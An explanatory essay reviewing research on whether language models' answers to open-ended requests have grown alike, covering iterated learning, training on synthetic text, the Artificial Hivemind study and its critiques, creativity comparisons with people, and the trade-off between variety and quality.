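When a learner has no bias, its answers change only through drift. A learner that only counts its samples has no basis for giving an answer that is missing from them. A learner whose prior allows for some variety keeps assigning missing answers a small probability, as the sequence generators in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* did.

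A chain of models might converge on the answers that are easiest for that kind of model to learn, even if those answers were neither the most popular at the start nor the best. This could sometimes be useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that chains of a very simple kind of network can settle on a structured language instead of degenerating. The theory would need to cover more realistic networks before it could predict much about language models.

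In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed a related effect without any training. They asked models to rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for fifty rounds. When a model always chose the most probable token, it soon fell into a loop. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama-3.1-8B settled on a different pair of sentences. When the models sampled tokens instead, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. The loops depended on the model as well as the starting text, as iterated learning would predict, although these models only rephrased text and did not change between rounds.

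### What developers train on

New web pages still include fresh human text, so real pretraining is not a closed loop. Vu and colleagues compared what developers had disclosed about three model families. Early versions of Llama, GPT and Phi drew on overlapping sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Where successive versions had documented data, developers reused old datasets and added new ones, which is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

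Developers include some synthetic text in training data on purpose. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 partly on textbook-style material written by a model, and described the data for Phi-3 as a mixture of public web pages and synthetic text. Developers choose or filter such material, so its effects depend on how they select it as well as on its share of the training data.

The proportion of synthetic text that enters training data by accident is much less certain. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40 percent of content on some popular sites, such as Quora, is now AI-generated. But text from a good model is hard to tell from human writing, as the arithmetic for detectors shows. People also choose which outputs to post, so the synthetic text on the web is a selected sample of what models produce.

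Experiments on repeated training mostly use small models or fine-tune existing ones for a few rounds. They show that training only on model outputs can destroy variety, and that including old and fresh human data prevents much of the damage. Outsiders can't use these results to estimate how many rare, good answers today's largest models have lost through repeated training, because they don't know how much of the training data came from earlier models or how developers selected it. Most developers stopped publishing details of their training data after 2023.

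## Have current models become alike, and has quality suffered?

Outsiders can't see most developers' training data, but they can give many models the same request and compare the answers. When asked for something with no single right answer, such as a slogan or a metaphor, a model tends to give similar answers each time, and models from different companies tend to give similar answers to each other. The evidence that the answers have become worse is much weaker.

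### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compiled Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times at a temperature of 1. They reported 25 of the models in detail.

To compare answers, they used an *embedding*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Each model answered each request 50 times, and for 79 percent of the model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

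Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of phone cases shared whole phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that current models may be alike because developers share data sources or train on text from other models, but they did not test any cause. Training on other models' text did make models more alike in the experiments on repeated training.

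### Ratings from 25 people per answer

The same study collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Most datasets of this kind have only a few raters per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others dislike.

Jiang and colleagues compared people's average ratings with scores from reward models and language model judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally good or disagreed most about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because answers of nearly equal quality leave little difference for any score to detect, and disagreement makes an average of 25 ratings less precise.

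The mismatch still matters for training because a reward model may give different scores to two answers that people like equally. Preference training can exaggerate even a small difference in scores, so the trained model may nearly always give the same one.

### One dominant metaphor

The study's best-known result concerns metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 of them from 25 models and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 newer models and found that a two-dimensional plot captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Three methods of grouping the full data each produced more than two clusters.

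They also had a language model label what each of their 750 time metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The shares total more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and a weaver in 3.3 percent.

The two clusters therefore described the answers poorly, but the corrected description makes the popular answer look even more dominant. Many of the rarer comparisons came from answers that listed several options. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and the overall variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common comparisons. But answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics, so the river figure overstates how concentrated answers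 are in general.

### How similar are answers with different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 that answers to different requests score, partly because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

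In the original study, 61 percent of answer pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains after the stricter comparison. In the newer models Schaeffer and colleagues tested, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. This supports the basic measurement, but a score of 0.8 can't establish that two answers contain the same idea.

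Another statistic is harder to interpret. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. The 50 would all come from one model if each model wrote distinctively, and from about 22 of the 25 models if they were interchangeable, because a random 50 has a 12 percent chance of leaving out any given model. Eight lies between the two, and nobody has measured the same figure for 25 human writers.

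### Changing the request

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to preserve variety during training, because changing the sampling method had helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about other remedies. They tested five rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images and one that asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose.

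All five made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were any good. As with verbalized sampling, the experiment is evidence that rewording a request can reduce the popular answer's share without retraining the model. A chatbot's provider could add such wording automatically.

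### Are models more alike than people?

Neither study compared the models with people. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to seven models from different developers and, for comparison, to 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an ordinary object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they give a chain of words, each prompted by the last, and in the Divergent Association Task, they list ten unrelated words.

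The table gives each group's average originality and the average distance between its members' answers. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a higher figure means more variety.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
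| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual models were about as original as individual people, but the models were much more alike as a group. Similar phrasing explained part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett used only one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Test, the distance was 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, so the gap was about half its original size. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising a $200 reward, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

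Some human participants could have used a language model, which would have made the human group look less varied. The researchers checked for this by looking at answers that other studies had collected in person before chatbots became common, and found broadly similar variety. A greater limitation is that they scored originality by how far an answer's meaning was from the prompt. A useless suggestion can score well, so the table compares novelty more than quality.

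Essays show a similar pattern. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study in which each additional essay added less variety to a collection, and the decline was faster for essays by models than for essays by people.

### Are models becoming more alike over time?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped models by release date and measured the distance between answers from different developers' models. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the Infinity-Chat requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

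The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the distance declined every time. But the size of the decline depends heavily on the task, and most everyday requests are more like those in Infinity-Chat. Changes in length or format could also explain part of the larger drop. Patel and colleagues treated each model's list of uses as one text and did not control for its length. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, one version of the instructions produced longer answers and lowered the distance between models by 0.03.

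The study also doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether newer models have converged on better ideas or just more common ones.

### Base models and their trained versions

Comparing a model before and after the later stages of training helps show where the likeness comes from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used the 100 Infinity-Chat requests to study two sizes each of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. Each started as a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, and then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The requests with the most uniform answers after fine-tuning also had the most uniform answers at the end.

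Preference training therefore can't be the main reason answers to these requests are alike. It can have a larger effect on other tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on typicality bias, the variety of Tulu 3's poems roughly halved during preference training.

Fine-tuning might make models alike, or it might bring out something the base model had already learned. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none covered the five test topics or used the expected comparisons. The model still developed a clear favourite metaphor for four of the five topics.

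The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share was only 1 to 12 percent. When it used a comparison to food, which the model had never made on its own, the model did not start using it. The model began to compare time to a sandwich only after the researchers added five to seven copies of the same example.

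This is fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning can reinforce a popular answer more easily than it can introduce a rare one. It does not show that fine-tuning suppresses better answers, because the researchers chose the food metaphors to be implausible and did not compare their quality with that of the usual ones.

Base models also became more uniform when the prompt contained a chatbot-style opening. When simply completing a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave varied comparisons, from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87 percent of completions. With the same opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of completions, respectively. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

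Fortier and colleagues infer that models learn these preferences in pretraining and that later training reveals and amplifies them. That fits their results, but they did not examine the pretraining text, and a preliminary check found that a comparison's frequency in that text can't by itself predict which comparison wins. Recent web text may also include earlier chatbots' answers, so a base model could have learned some of its preferences from models that had already been through later training.

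The choice of fine-tuning data still matters. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which started from the fine-tuned Think version and was then trained on more varied sources, regained about 40 percent of the variety that Think had lost on a typical task. Changing the whole collection of data can have a large effect, even if a single unusual example may have little.

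### Why likeness doesn't show that better answers were lost

Suppose several models each recommend the bus 60 percent of the time, the tram 30 percent and the footpath 10 percent, with quality scores of 6, 7 and 9 as before. Two models' answers match 46 percent of the time, and average quality is 6.6. If later versions all recommend the footpath 90 percent of the time and split the rest evenly, answers match about 82 percent of the time and average quality rises to 8.75. If they recommend the bus 90 percent of the time instead, answers match just as often, but average quality falls to 6.2.

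A similarity score would be just as high whether models converged on good answers or poor ones, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. The evidence that different models often choose the same wrong answer comes mainly from questions with an answer key. Metaphors and slogans have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on readers or other models to judge them.

Judged one at a time, models' outputs are often about as good as people's. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models and people eight tasks involving inventive use of language, and models averaged 0.52 against 0.48 for people. The loss of variety may still hurt performance on some tasks. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a study by Peter West and Christopher Potts in which base models outperformed versions with further training on tasks that called for unpredictable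 output, including creative writing.

Karouzos and colleagues' model judge, by contrast, strongly preferred stories from the trained versions of Olmo 3, even though those stories varied less in meaning. The vocabulary in the Think version's stories became more varied. The two findings are compatible if training makes a typical story more coherent but removes some of the surprising ones.

### Counting only good answers

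One way to measure variety and quality together is to count only the different answers that are good enough. Suppose a base model writes ten different stories, three of which are worth reading. A trained model writes only five different stories, each in two slightly different versions, but all are worth reading. The trained model has half the variety but produces five different good stories instead of three.

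Alexander Shypula and colleagues took this approach and, according to Fortier and colleagues, found that preference-trained models can do better than base and fine-tuned models once the measure of variety accounts for quality. The result depends on where the researcher sets the standard for a good answer and how reliably a person or program applies it.

How much of the lost variety was among correct answers also depends on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers from Olmo 3, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On mathematics tests, 57 to 64 percent remained, so the models had also lost some of the different ways of reaching a correct answer.

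Such a loss can matter even if single answers improve. On HumanEval, the Think version solved 87.7 percent of problems in one attempt and the Instruct version solved 81.2 percent. With sixteen attempts, Instruct did better, solving 98.2 percent to Think's 95.7. Think is therefore the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, while Instruct is better for someone who can test sixteen programs and keep one that works.

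Two models that were both about 49 percent accurate on algebra problems also gained different amounts from a majority vote. The model with twice as much variety among its correct solutions gained 15 points, and the other gained 7. Its wrong answers were probably more scattered too, because different correct solutions all count as votes for the same final answer, so their variety wouldn't by itself explain the larger gain.

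On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a majority vote lowered every model's accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling confidently on the misconception. The popular answer displaced the better one in this case, but the test is made up of questions where that is likely.

The trade-off between variety and quality may not be fixed. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes generating text with a base model and its trained version together, to combine the base model's variety with the trained version's quality.

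### When people write with AI

If people adopt models' suggestions, uniform answers can make human writing more uniform too. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged those writers' stories more creative and better written than stories by people working alone, but the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

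The same suggestions can produce both results. Suppose ten writers work independently, each with a 10 percent chance of having an excellent idea. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Now suppose a model raises each writer's chance to 15 percent but gives all ten the same idea. Each writer is more likely to have an excellent idea, but the group's chance falls to 15 percent. Real writers change the suggestions they receive, so the actual effect should be smaller.

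Other experiments suggest the effect depends on the model and on how people use it. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Only InstructGPT significantly reduced the variety of the essays. In a 2025 experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, people saw ideas from earlier participants, and in some cases from AI, before adding their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative.

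Ashkinaze and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that AI always narrows what people produce. A model's suggestions add variety if they differ from what a group would have thought of anyway, and reduce it if they replace many separate ideas with the same few. Asking different models may not restore much of the lost variety, because the seven models in Wenger and Kenett's main comparison were much more alike than people, even though each came from a different developer.
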